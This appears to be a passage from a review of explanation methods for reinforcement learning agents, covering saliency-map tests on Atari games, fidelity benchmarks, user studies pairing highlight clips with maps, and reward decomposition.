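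Some of the claims could not be tested. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another was that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its target. It is unclear what observation would show either claim to be false.

Eight of the claims came from Greydanus and colleagues, including their account of the Pong "kill shot", and none of the eight was tested. The kill-shot claim is that the agent relies on the ball's predictable path and not on the ball itself. Someone could test this by nudging the ball off course while the agent lines up the shot and seeing whether the paddle follows.

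### Why changing the game is a better test than blurring it

A saliency method that blurs part of the screen makes a change and measures the effect, as an experiment does, but it changes only the picture, after the game has drawn it. The ball's position and speed are unchanged, while the network receives an image that the game could never produce.

Blurring also cannot separate ideas that occupy the same pixels. In Breakout, a gap on the left of the brick wall is a tunnel, but it is also a place where the agent has recently scored. Blurring the gap can show only that something about those pixels matters, not whether it is the tunnel, the position or the recent scoring. Moving the gap to the right helps separate the first two, because it is still a tunnel but no longer on the left.

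Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend changes to the game that leave the idea in question intact. They also recommend stating each claim in a fixed form:

{some objects} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {some representation}, resulting in {some behaviour}

For Breakout, the claim becomes that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves its paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. Someone can then test this by changing the bricks and checking whether the paddle moves as the claim predicts.

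They tested three claims of this kind on agents they had trained themselves, using versions of the games in which they could set the position of every object. They made gradient, blur and object maps of the same altered situations.

In Breakout, once the ball gets through a tunnel in the wall, it bounces between the wall and the ceiling and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues had seen the tunnel's location light up on the value map and stay lit until the tunnel was finished. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways, including the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright, but it dimmed when the wall moved left and brightened when the wall moved right. The paddle had been on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the brightness still depended on where the tunnel was.

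**The score in Amidar.** Amidar resembles Pac-Man, with a player who has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player, which suggested that the agent was using the score as a guide to where it was on a familiar route. The researchers altered the display in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. But the score stayed about as bright on the maps as before, and changes in brightness had little to do with changes in reward. For the object maps, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. (The paper's text describes all but one of these as insignificant, while its table shows all but one to be significant. They are weak in either case.)

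**Enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed to be brighter when they were near the player, suggesting that the agent had learned to watch for them. On the object maps, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relationship between distance and brightness in 1,000 frames of play, and brightness hardly changed when they moved enemies nearer or farther. They report the same for the blur maps, but their figures are less clear-cut. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter on the blur maps when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a weak effect, so distance probably did not cause the pattern.

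### What the experiments refute

The experiments refute a common way of reading saliency maps. If a map highlights a tunnel or an enemy, that is not good evidence that the agent recognises tunnels or keeps track of how close the enemy is.

In the game Amidar, the saliency maps highlighted the score, which a human player could ignore, and the agent did play differently when the score changed. The agent therefore depended on the score, as the maps suggested, but the proposed explanation of how it used the score lacked support.

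The tunnel and enemy experiments also measured only the brightness of the maps, not whether the agent aimed at the tunnel or avoided the enemies. An agent that always digs in the same place might well aim at its usual tunnel but fail to use one elsewhere.

The planted-cue result still holds because it depends on a much simpler claim, that the agent uses certain pixels at the top of the screen. Nobody had to infer a concept such as "tunnel" or "danger" from the map. The experiment also included control agents, which had hint pixels in the same place but with useless values. A method that marked any unusual pixels would have marked them for both kinds of agent.

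Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring, meaning that they can suggest hypotheses to test by other means. For example, Greydanus and colleagues found that their maps of some partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents marked the corridors but not the ghosts. This led them to look at the reward, where they noticed that the agents received zero, not a penalty, when a ghost caught them. They could confirm this without the maps.

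### Scrambling the network

Another way to test a saliency method is to destroy what the agent has learned and see whether the maps change. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this "sanity check" for image classifiers in 2018. The tester randomises the output layer's weights and makes a new map of the same image, then repeats this layer by layer back to the input. The maps should look less and less like the original. If they don't, the method is probably tracing the outlines in the image, which it could do without a trained network.

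Huber and colleagues (2021) applied this check to the argmax rule, their version of layer-wise relevance propagation, using 1,000 states from the regular Pac-Man agent's play. They compared the original and new maps on three measures of similarity. They also compared each new map with an inverted copy of the original, in case scrambling had only swapped light and dark.

The maps depended on the learned weights, but scrambling the last two layers changed the maps too little. Those layers convert the image features detected by the filters into a separate Q-value for each action. A map that hardly changes when they are scrambled will look much the same whichever action it is supposed to explain. Huber and colleagues note that methods that distinguish between outputs tend to have other faults, such as producing noisy maps or leaving out some of the layers.

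Other versions of relevance propagation have a similar problem. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows an example in which the standard method's map of a bird still showed the bird's shape after the researchers scrambled several blocks of an image classifier.

The check can rule a method out, but a method that passes may still be unfaithful, because its maps could change with the weights and still mark the wrong things. Failing the check may not be decisive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images used. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that sends only positive signals back through the network, was among the methods that did badly in the original tests, but it passed when each image combined several objects and only one of them determined the right answer.

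In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) defend guided backpropagation on practical grounds. One of their game-playing agents was already scoring over 3,000 points when they made separate maps for the value and advantage parts of its network. The value map was strong but chaotic, which led them to two programming errors they would not have suspected from the score: a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how the two parts joined. They judged the maps by eye, and finding two bugs does not prove that the method is faithful in general. Still, the maps must have reflected something about the network, because the bugs were real.

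### A benchmark of five methods

Huber, Limmer and André compared five methods that hide or blur parts of the screen: the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE, LIME and Occlusion Sensitivity. Occlusion Sensitivity slides a small black square across the screen and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls. They trained DQN agents on two games that such agents play well (Breakout and Space Invaders) and two that they play badly (Pac-Man and Frostbite), then tested the methods on 1,000 states from each game.

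Most of the methods passed the sanity check, but the blur method's maps depended little on the output layer. The researchers tried two changes to find out why. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made almost no difference. Scoring only the effect on the chosen action, rather than the total effect on all actions, made the maps depend far more on the output layer. The problem was therefore in the scoring formula, as Puri and colleagues had argued when they introduced SARFA.

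The second test measured fidelity more directly. It began with the whole screen hidden and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, starting with those the map ranked as most important. After each step, the agent processed the partly uncovered screen, and the researchers recorded its output for the action it had originally chosen. If the map ranked the pixels well, this output should rise quickly. The method's score was the area under the resulting curve.

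The researchers ran four versions of this test. They hid the screen with either random noise or black, and they measured either the Q-value of the chosen action or its advantage, which leaves out how good the situation is. They also included maps with random rankings as a baseline. The table shows which method scored highest on average in each version.

| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
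|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion | SARFA | RISE | RISE |
| Frostbite | Occlusion | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
| Space Invaders | LIME | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
| Breakout | LIME | LIME | LIME | RISE |

The blur method never came first, and in two cases a random map beat all five methods. This happened even though the researchers had tried 4,918 combinations of settings and kept those that did well on this kind of test, within a limit of three seconds per map.

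SARFA's results fit its aim of isolating what matters to the choice of action. With black, it scored highest for the advantage in three of four games. The other methods regularly marked the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at did. The displayed score is a good clue to how well the game is going, but it is usually little help in deciding which way to move.

However, much of the ranking depends on how the screen was hidden. In Pac-Man, Occlusion Sensitivity with a black square scored 3.08 on the Q-value test with black, where a random map scored 0.53. On the test with noise, it scored only 0.54, below the random map's 0.85. When the researchers changed the square from black to grey, the scores reversed, to 0.32 with black and 2.98 with noise. The same method on the same agent can therefore score well above or below a random map, depending on what the method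 and the test each use to hide the screen. With a grey square or a blur, Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA also beat the random map in the two cases where the random map had come first, but they then did poorly on the test with black.

A method that hides things with black measures how the agent reacts to black patches, and a test that also uses black favours that method. Neither necessarily shows what the agent relies on in a normal game. The problem extends beyond Atari agents. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, describes such tests as sensitive to what replaces the hidden pixels, how large the hidden areas are and which output the tester measures. Someone who wants to know why an agent chose an action has some reason to prefer SARFA to the blur method, but the benchmark does not show that any method is generally faithful.

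### Following saliency through training

Researchers can also look for common patterns in saliency maps across many agents, then check those patterns against the agents' behaviour. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this while the agents were still learning. They measured the share of saliency that falls on each object, which they call "attention", although their agents had no attention layers.

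They took 50 game situations and labelled the pixels of every object of interest, such as the ball, paddle, bricks and score in Breakout. At regular points in training, they made saliency maps of these situations with layer-wise relevance propagation, added up the saliency within each object and averaged the results. The situations stayed the same, so any change in an object's share had to come from changes in the agent's weights. This addresses the worry behind the sanity checks, because a method that only traced outlines would give the same shares throughout training.

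They trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms on each of four Atari games. In Breakout, all the agents developed similarly at first, with saliency shifting from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle before their play noticeably improved. They later diverged, and the bricks ended up with about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN or its variant QR-DQN, compared with about 20% in agents trained with A2C or PPO. In all four games, agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar saliency profiles than agents trained with different ones.

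The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any agent. So the maps had correctly indicated which agents depended on the bricks, even though agents with similar scores could differ in this.

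Beylier and colleagues also looked for the cause. DQN and QR-DQN store past experience and train on it repeatedly, while A2C and PPO learn from recent play. When the researchers greatly shrank the DQN agents' store, the bricks' share fell to about 25%, and the agents coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so store size is probably only part of the explanation.

They tested the effect of rewards with a version of Pong that had two balls. In one variant, only the first ball affected the reward. In another, the agent also earned a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed. The first ball received more saliency than the second in the first variant, and less in the other. In trials where an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the one that had received more saliency. Agents in the first variant still sometimes went for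 the second ball, which had also received some saliency.

A third experiment used a simulated human arm that had to press the right one of four buttons. The agents seemed to rely heavily on their sense of the arm's position, which was enough because the buttons never moved. Saliency on the buttons was significantly higher in agents trained with moving buttons (p = 0.009).

Beylier and colleagues answer much of the criticism that saliency maps are subjective. They measured saliency numerically instead of relying on impressions of a few frames, compared groups of agents that differed in a known way, and checked the results against behaviour. They repeated the main Atari and Pong analyses with two gradient methods and the blur method, and found the same overall patterns. The result for the arm was less secure because it was not significant when they repeated the analysis with a gradient method.

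Some subjectivity remains because a person has to decide which objects to label. The agent may be using distances and speeds, which are hard to label. An object's share of the saliency also depends on its size and on the saliency method. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in Pong, it received more saliency even before the agent had learned anything. In their two-ball game, relevance propagation placed most of the saliency on the objects, while the other three methods placed more than 60% of it on the background. A statement such as "60% of the agent's attention is on the bricks" therefore has little meaning by itself. It is safer to say that the bricks matter more to one group of agents than to another, if the researchers used the same images and method for both groups.

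The profiles also average over many situations, so they do not explain a single decision, which was the original purpose of a saliency map. Recolouring the bricks confirmed that the DQN agents depended on them, but did not show what the agents used them for. An agent might use the bricks to find a tunnel, to judge where the ball will bounce or to recognise how far the game has progressed, and the bricks could receive the same share of saliency in each case.

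## What happens when clips and saliency maps are shown together?

Researchers can test a saliency map by recolouring bricks or planting a cue, but most people who see one will just watch the agent play with parts of the screen highlighted and draw their own conclusions. In 2021, Huber and colleagues published what they believed was the first user study of clips and saliency maps together. Viewers understood the agents better when the clips showed important moments. Adding maps made little difference, and in one case may have made things worse.

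### Why combine them?

Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a family car that could read traffic signs and adjust its speed. On one drive it slowed down far more than seemed necessary. The people inside could not tell whether it had misread a sign, the cruise control had malfunctioned, or they had missed a sign themselves. They spent the rest of the drive trying to work out what had happened and whether it would happen again.

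A saliency map might have helped explain that one slowdown, but only clips from other drives could show whether the car often brakes like this.

Research on image classifiers also suggested that saliency maps need to be supplemented with other information. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw maps predicted a classifier's decisions better than people who did not, but were still right only about 60% of the time. The study recommended adding global information to explanations of single decisions.

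Huber and colleagues expected a good choice of clips to matter most when people had to pick the better of two agents, because clips show what an agent does. They expected saliency maps to matter most when people had to explain an agent's strategy, because maps show what the agent responds to. The results supported only the first prediction.

### Three agents and four kinds of video

Participants watched three Pac-Man agents, each trained for five million steps. One was the regular agent, the power-pill agent earned a reward only for power pills, and the fear-ghosts agent received an extra penalty for getting caught. Pac-Man always has to eat an ordinary pellet just before reaching a power pill, so the researchers rewarded the power-pill agent whenever the score rose by 50 to 99 points in one step.

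Each participant saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or likelihood-based clips, which came from random points in the recording. (In a 2020 preprint of the study, Huber and colleagues called the likelihood-based clips "random" summaries.) Half of each group saw plain videos, and the other half saw the same videos with green saliency maps made using the argmax rule.

A random draw can be unusually informative or unusually dull, so the researchers made ten likelihood-based summaries and randomly assigned one to each participant. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV produces only one summary from a given recording, so everyone in the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV groups watched the same five clips of each agent. Their results therefore depend on how good those fifteen clips were.

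The 133 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 33 or 34 in each of the four groups. Most had last played Pac-Man more than five years earlier. They read the rules, played the game and had to pass a quiz before going on. Those who would see saliency maps also read an explanation of them and took a quiz on it. Everyone earned $4, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

The researchers blacked out the lower part of the screen so that nobody could judge an agent by its score. They also tracked who played and paused the videos, and excluded people who watched too little. This removed five participants from the analysis of one task and eleven from the other.

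### How the researchers scored the answers

The participants first analysed the agents one at a time. For each agent, they wrote a short description of its strategy and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it. The options were Pac-Man, ordinary pellets, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries.

Two of the researchers who had trained the agents wrote the answer key before the study began. Participants gained a point for each object they chose that was part of the agent's goal or its main source of information. They lost a point for each object unrelated to the agent's reward, and half a point for each object that was related to the reward but that the agent did not focus on. For the power-pill agent, choosing Pac-Man and power pills scored 2, and adding ghosts lowered the score to 1. Anyone who chose more than three objects scored zero.

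The researchers counted Pac-Man as a correct answer for all three agents because they regarded its position as the agents' main source of information. This affects how some of the results should be interpreted.

An independent coder sorted the written descriptions into 67 ideas, which the researchers merged into 16 groups, such as "avoid ghosts" and "eat power pills". Each group added a point to a description's score, subtracted one or left it unchanged, depending on the agent. Someone who wrote that the power-pill agent goes for power pills, ignores ghosts and chases cherries would have gained two points and lost one.

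Participants then watched the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average game score in the recordings. There were three pairs, so a person who guessed would get 1.5 right on average.

### Better clips helped

The table shows each group's average results. The object scores are totals for all three agents. The paper gives some agent-choice results as totals and others as fractions, so they all appear here as totals out of three. Satisfaction is on a scale from 1 to 5 and refers to the task of analysing single agents.

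| Clips | Maps | Object score | Correct agent choices (out of 3) | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-based | No | 1.5 | 1.63 | 3.17 |
| Likelihood-based | Yes | 0.73 | 1.95 | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.63 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 2.13 | 3.52 |

Without maps, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were better at choosing the important objects than people who saw likelihood-based clips (2.5 against 1.5, p = 0.008). They also chose the better agent more often (2.1 against 1.63, p = 0.014). The likelihood-based group did only slightly better than guessing when choosing between agents, and the difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.91).

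Among people who saw saliency maps, the better clips made an even larger difference to the choice of objects (2.55 against 0.73, p = 0.00003), but no significant difference to the choice of agents (2.13 against 1.95, p = 0.18).

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were especially useful for working out what an agent was trying to do. People who saw them named the agent's particular goal more often, both when choosing objects and when writing descriptions. One wrote, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!" These viewers were also more satisfied with the videos when analysing single agents, but the difference was not significant when they chose between agents.

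The 2021 study extends Amir and Amir's finding about important moments to neural-network agents that learn from pixels. It also shows that the benefit goes beyond ranking agents by skill.

A lot was still unclear to the participants. Huber later put their score in the object task at 37% of the maximum.

### Maps made little difference

None of the tests found a significant benefit from adding maps. Two came close.

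Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, those who also had maps scored 2.13 for their written descriptions, compared with 1.50 for those without maps (p = 0.088). Among people who saw likelihood-based clips, those with maps got 1.95 of the three agent choices right on average, compared with 1.63 for those without (p = 0.062).

Huber and colleagues call these results marginally significant and see them as signs of potential. The evidence is weaker than the p-values make it seem. The paper reports nine tests of whether maps helped, and if maps had no effect, about one of the nine would still be expected to give a p-value below 0.1. The tests also appear to have looked only for improvements. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.18 and 0.12. The main results for the clips would still be significant after doubling.

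*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), an earlier study that also asked people to describe an agent's strategy, found a similar marginal benefit from saliency maps (p = 0.086). This lends some support to the written-description result, though both results are weak.

But the better descriptions may not reflect a better understanding. The improvement came mainly from people who wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man. The maps highlighted that area, and the answer key gave a point for mentioning it for all three agents. If one in five viewers had read this off the maps and written it about every agent, that alone would account for nearly the whole gain.

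This would be a real improvement if the agents did rely mostly on the area around Pac-Man. They may have, but nobody had a way to check this directly, and the argmax rule produces concentrated maps by design. The people who mentioned Pac-Man's surroundings had understood the maps, but they had understood the agents only if the maps were faithful.

Participants who saw saliency maps were slightly better at choosing between two agents, but they seldom mentioned the green highlighting when they explained their choices. The maps may have influenced them without their saying so, or the group may have done better by chance.

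By contrast, people who saw likelihood-based clips with maps had the lowest object scores in the study, 0.73 compared with 1.5 for the same kind of clips without maps. The paper's p-value of 0.965 for this result comes from a test for improvement, so it does not mean that the maps had no effect. A test for harm on the same data would give about 0.035.

Nobody had predicted that maps would do harm, and with so many comparisons, the result may well be due to chance. But the difference is larger than either of the two encouraging ones, and the paper discusses it only briefly. Huber and colleagues suggest that the maps added little there because the clips did not show meaningful situations. That could explain why the maps failed to help, but not why people did worse with them.

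### Why didn't the maps help more?

Huber and colleagues suggest several reasons, most of which concern how people saw and interpreted the maps.

Saliency maps on a moving video are hard to follow. Each map appeared for only a fraction of a second, and viewers had to watch the game at the same time. One participant complained that the green area "needed to be bigger or more prominent". The researchers had used a rule that marks few areas, blended each map into the next and let people pause the video, but they concluded that these measures were not enough. Earlier studies that found some benefit from maps had used still images.

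This explanation is plausible, but the study could not test it because no group saw the maps on still images. Huber used still images in two later studies and got better results. Those studies also replaced the maps with other kinds of explanation, so they do not show how much of the problem was due to video.

People without a background in AI may also misread saliency maps. In pilot tests, some viewers thought an agent was good when it attended to many parts of the screen, because it seemed to consider more information. In fact, the agent had not yet learned which information was important. One participant in the main study was unsure whether to prefer an AI that "looked" around more or one that concentrated on a small area.

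A saliency map is easier to interpret for an image classifier than for a reinforcement learning agent. If a classifier labels a picture as a dog and the map marks the dog's head, the viewer has learned most of what the map can show. But when a map marks the corridor to Pac-Man's left, the viewer still has to work out whether the agent is trying to enter or avoid it, and how this fits into a plan that may take hundreds of steps.

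Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. Even when analysing single agents, they referred to the green highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers. Most people relied on what Pac-Man did. One wrote that the highlights "didn't seem to help much". This fits most of the results, since maps can't help or hinder people much if they ignore them.

The maps may also have contained little that would have helped. The researchers' sanity checks had shown that the maps did not distinguish well between actions, so a viewer who studied them closely might still not have learned why Pac-Man turned left instead of right. The maps also did not help people tell the agents' goals apart. Huber and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents did not focus directly on the objects they were pursuing. The power-pill agent, for example, might find its way to power pills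 without relying on the pixels that show them. But it may have relied on those pixels and the argmax rule may have left them out of the maps.

Slower, clearer saliency maps should help if the problem was presentation, but if the maps were uninformative, a better display would only make that easier to see. Huber and colleagues think the difficulties lay mainly in presentation. However, they tested only one kind of map and one way of showing it, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

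Saliency maps on video helped the students in Greydanus and colleagues' study, who watched two Breakout agents that differed in what they attended to. Huber and colleagues instead used Pac-Man agents that differed in their rewards, and they acknowledge that agents with different goals may have been a poor choice for showing what saliency maps can do.

### Did AI training help people read the maps?

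Nineteen of the participants had taken a course on AI or did research on it. Among them, those who saw saliency maps did better at choosing between agents than those who did not. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, for example, the average was 2.5 correct choices out of three with maps and 1.6 without.

These averages come from groups of only four and five people, after two of the nineteen were left out because they had not watched enough of the videos for this task. The group of four got ten of its twelve choices right, and the group of five got eight of fifteen. The researchers had not planned this comparison and did not test whether the difference was significant. Participants with AI training showed no similar advantage from maps when choosing objects.

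Huber nevertheless concludes that saliency maps could be a valuable debugging tool for people with AI expertise. The 2021 study provides only weak evidence for this, but there is better evidence elsewhere. For example, Rosynski and colleagues found two programming errors with the help of their maps.

### A test of maps is also a test of clips

The study could not include a group that saw only saliency maps, because a map explains the agent's decision in a particular state, and someone has to choose that state. Huber and colleagues regarded the likelihood-based clips with maps as the nearest substitute, since random selection at least does not favour important moments.

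Every study of saliency maps has to choose which frames to show, although many do not discuss this choice. Researchers may pick a few interesting frames by hand or use frames from the first minute of play. Participants then learn from the selection of frames as well as from the maps.

In the 2021 study, the conclusions about saliency maps would have depended on which clips they were tested with, even though the agents and the method for making the maps were the same. With only likelihood-based clips, the researchers would have reported that maps might help people choose between agents but seemed to make them worse at identifying important objects. With only HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, they would have found no effect on either task and a possible benefit for written descriptions.

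The earlier study that found a marginal benefit for written descriptions used states that its researchers hand-picked as meaningful. Huber and colleagues think this may be why its result resembled theirs for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and not for likelihood-based ones. The choice of positions may also matter in the chess study by Puri and colleagues, in which SARFA maps helped players solve puzzles. In a puzzle, one move matters a great deal, and the maps might be less useful in the quiet positions that make up much of a normal game.

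A study that compares explanations of single decisions should test them all on the same states, and preferably choose those states in more than one way. Otherwise, well-chosen states could make a poor kind of saliency map look useful, or uninformative states could hide the benefits of a good one.

### What the study could not test

The study used one game, one way of choosing important clips and one kind of saliency map. Pac-Man suits this research because its rules are simple and agents can develop visibly different strategies. The results may not be the same for a robot or a car, where viewers may not know what good behaviour looks like. A map more specific to the chosen action, such as SARFA's, might have done better.

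Huber and colleagues also had no direct access to the agents' reasoning. They gave the agents different rewards and treated these as a guide to what each agent was trying to do. But an agent's reward does not always reveal its strategy. In one of Huber's later studies, an agent trained with ordinary Pac-Man rewards focused mostly on normal pellets because the maze contained so many of them, even though they were worth the least.

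In the 2021 study, participants describing the regular agent got a point for writing that it ate blue ghosts but nothing for writing that it ate pellets. If that agent behaved like the later one, some people got no credit for a correct description. The researchers do seem to have considered how the agents played as well as their rewards, since participants got a point for noticing that the power-pill agent stayed in corners. Still, the answer key reflects the judgement of two people who knew the agents well.

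The test of trust was also indirect. Huber and colleagues asked people to choose an agent instead of asking how much they trusted each one. They reasoned that people would choose the agent they considered more reliable, particularly with money at stake. This has the advantage of measuring a decision, which has a correct answer, instead of an opinion.

But picking the better of two agents tests only part of what Lee and See mean by appropriate trust. It shows whether trust follows differences in ability, but not whether the overall level of trust is right, because someone who greatly overestimated both agents could still rank them correctly. Participants could plausibly have done so, since agents of this type play Pac-Man worse than the average person. The task also didn't measure when people would take control, unlike Huang and colleagues' driving study.

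People can also choose the wrong agent because they misunderstand the game rather than the agents. Huber notes that people often expect a Pac-Man agent that survives longer to score more, although an aggressive agent can earn far more by eating blue ghosts. Someone might therefore correctly see that one agent is careful and the other reckless, but still pick the wrong one.

### Showing maps only on request

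Huber and colleagues propose an interactive system that would first show a strategy summary without saliency maps, to give viewers a general idea of what the agent does. The system would show a map only when viewers asked what the agent was attending to at a particular moment.

This would reduce the amount of information people take in at once. The researchers acknowledge that it would not help people interpret a map correctly, so they want to add written explanations, perhaps presented by an animated character. They do not specify how the system would produce accurate text. A sentence such as "the agent is watching the ghost on the left" is a stronger claim than a patch of green, and Atrey and colleagues found that such claims often fail when tested.

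A system that shows maps only on request also depends on viewers knowing when to ask. Someone who sees Pac-Man turn away from a power pill might well want to know why. But viewers have no reason to ask when an agent does the right thing for the wrong reason, like the Breakout agents that read hints, even though a map could be most useful then. Since most participants made little use of maps that were always on screen, many might never request one.

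Huber's later studies used still images that participants could explore at their own pace. Based on these studies, Huber recommends interactive displays over video, but none of the displays in them included saliency maps. A fairer test of the 2021 proposal would use the same HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips to compare maps on video, maps on still frames, maps on request and no maps.

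## Do other explanations help more than saliency maps?

Saliency maps added little to well-chosen clips in the 2021 study, but viewers had only a moment to look at each map, which was overlaid on the moving game. Researchers have also shown maps of single decisions on still images, without a strategy summary.

In 2018, Iyer and colleagues tested their object maps on 40 people at the University of Pittsburgh. The first test was whether people could read the maps. Participants watched a five-second clip of Ms. Pac-Man twice, saw three object maps, and judged whether the maps belonged to the clip. In half of the 20 trials, the maps came from another clip in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They improved with practice, from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5%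 in the second.

Participants next had to predict Pac-Man's moves. Each of ten clips stopped just before Pac-Man had to choose a direction. Half the participants then saw three ordinary screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw object maps of the same three frames. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

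The averages combine situations with very different results. In one clip, Pac-Man was heading down and could turn left towards a cherry. Of the people who saw screenshots, 75% expected a left turn, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. The object maps marked the pellets below, and 60% of the people who saw them correctly predicted that Pac-Man would keep going down. Maps also helped in one other clip, while screenshots did better in a third.

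The comparison put the maps at a disadvantage because they replaced the screenshots and did not show the walls or what each object was. But object maps score each object by its effect on the Q-value of the agent's preferred action, so the last map was probably based on the move that people had to predict, which gave the maps an advantage. A stricter test would explain past decisions and then ask people to predict a new one.

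### Splitting a Q-value into parts

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran a test of this stricter kind. They compared saliency maps with reward decomposition, which shows what kinds of reward the agent expects from each action.

An ordinary Q-value is a single number, so it doesn't reveal whether the agent expects to eat pellets or to get caught by a ghost. With reward decomposition, the developers divide the reward into types before training. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type and chooses the action with the highest total:

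Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Here n is the number of reward types. Suppose Pac-Man can go left or right, and there are three types of reward:

| Type of reward | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating pellets | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| Eating blue ghosts | 0 | 14 | −14 |
| Getting caught | −1 | −9.5 | +8.5 |
| Total | 8 | 7.5 | +0.5 |

The totals for going left and right are nearly equal, but their parts show a large trade-off between a safe meal on the left and a risky chase on the right. If these were the only two actions, HIGHLIGHTS would give the state an importance of just 0.5 and probably leave it out of the summary, even though it reveals a lot about the agent's priorities.

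With many types of reward, a full list of differences could overwhelm the viewer. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) introduces "minimum sufficient explanations", which list the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. In the example, going left has a disadvantage of 14, so the explanation must include both the pellets (6) and the lower risk (8.5). If the lower risk had counted for 15, it would have been enough on its own.

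Researchers usually display the parts as a bar chart. The bars are more faithful to the agent's decision than saliency maps, because they show the numbers the agent adds up when it chooses an action. Those numbers may still be bad predictions, and the bars don't show what on the screen led to them. The method also can't explain an existing agent that learned only one Q-value for each action.

### What maps and reward bars each contributed

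Anderson and colleagues built a simple strategy game in which the agent must choose one of four map areas to attack at each decision. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points if it or its allies are damaged. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course.

Each participant went through 14 of the agent's decisions, predicting which object it would attack and then seeing what it did. One group saw nothing else. The other three groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both, but only after making each prediction. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

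Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The other comparisons suggest that the benefit came mainly from the bars rather than from combining them with maps. People who saw bars, with or without maps, scored higher than people who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps gave the marginal result mentioned earlier (p = 0.086). Anderson and colleagues do not report whether people with both explanations did better than people with bars alone, so it is unclear how much the maps added.

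The descriptions also differed in content. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. All eight people who noticed a flaw in the agent's estimates had also seen them. The agent expected large penalties for hitting allies even when it was attacking an enemy, although it never attacked an ally if it had another option. It had learned these estimates while it was still making random moves in training, some of which hit its allies. This would have been hard to discover by watching the trained agent play.

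Maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen maps. But about half of all participants had seen maps, so the difference could easily be chance.

None of the explanations made people steadily better at predicting the agent. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, none of the four groups did better than guessing.

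People with both explanations described the agent best, but for three of the decisions they made the worst predictions, and people with neither made the best. In one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Some of those with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen, and one complained that it was "confusing all around". The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups together.

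### Adding reward bars to important moments

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues replaced the saliency maps of the 2021 study with reward bars. In a highway simulator, four agents received different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and driving in the rightmost lane. The "Fast and Furious" agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. In Pac-Man, three agents gave different weights to pellets, power pills and blue ghosts. The researchers found in the highway simulator that splitting the reward did not make an agent perform worse.

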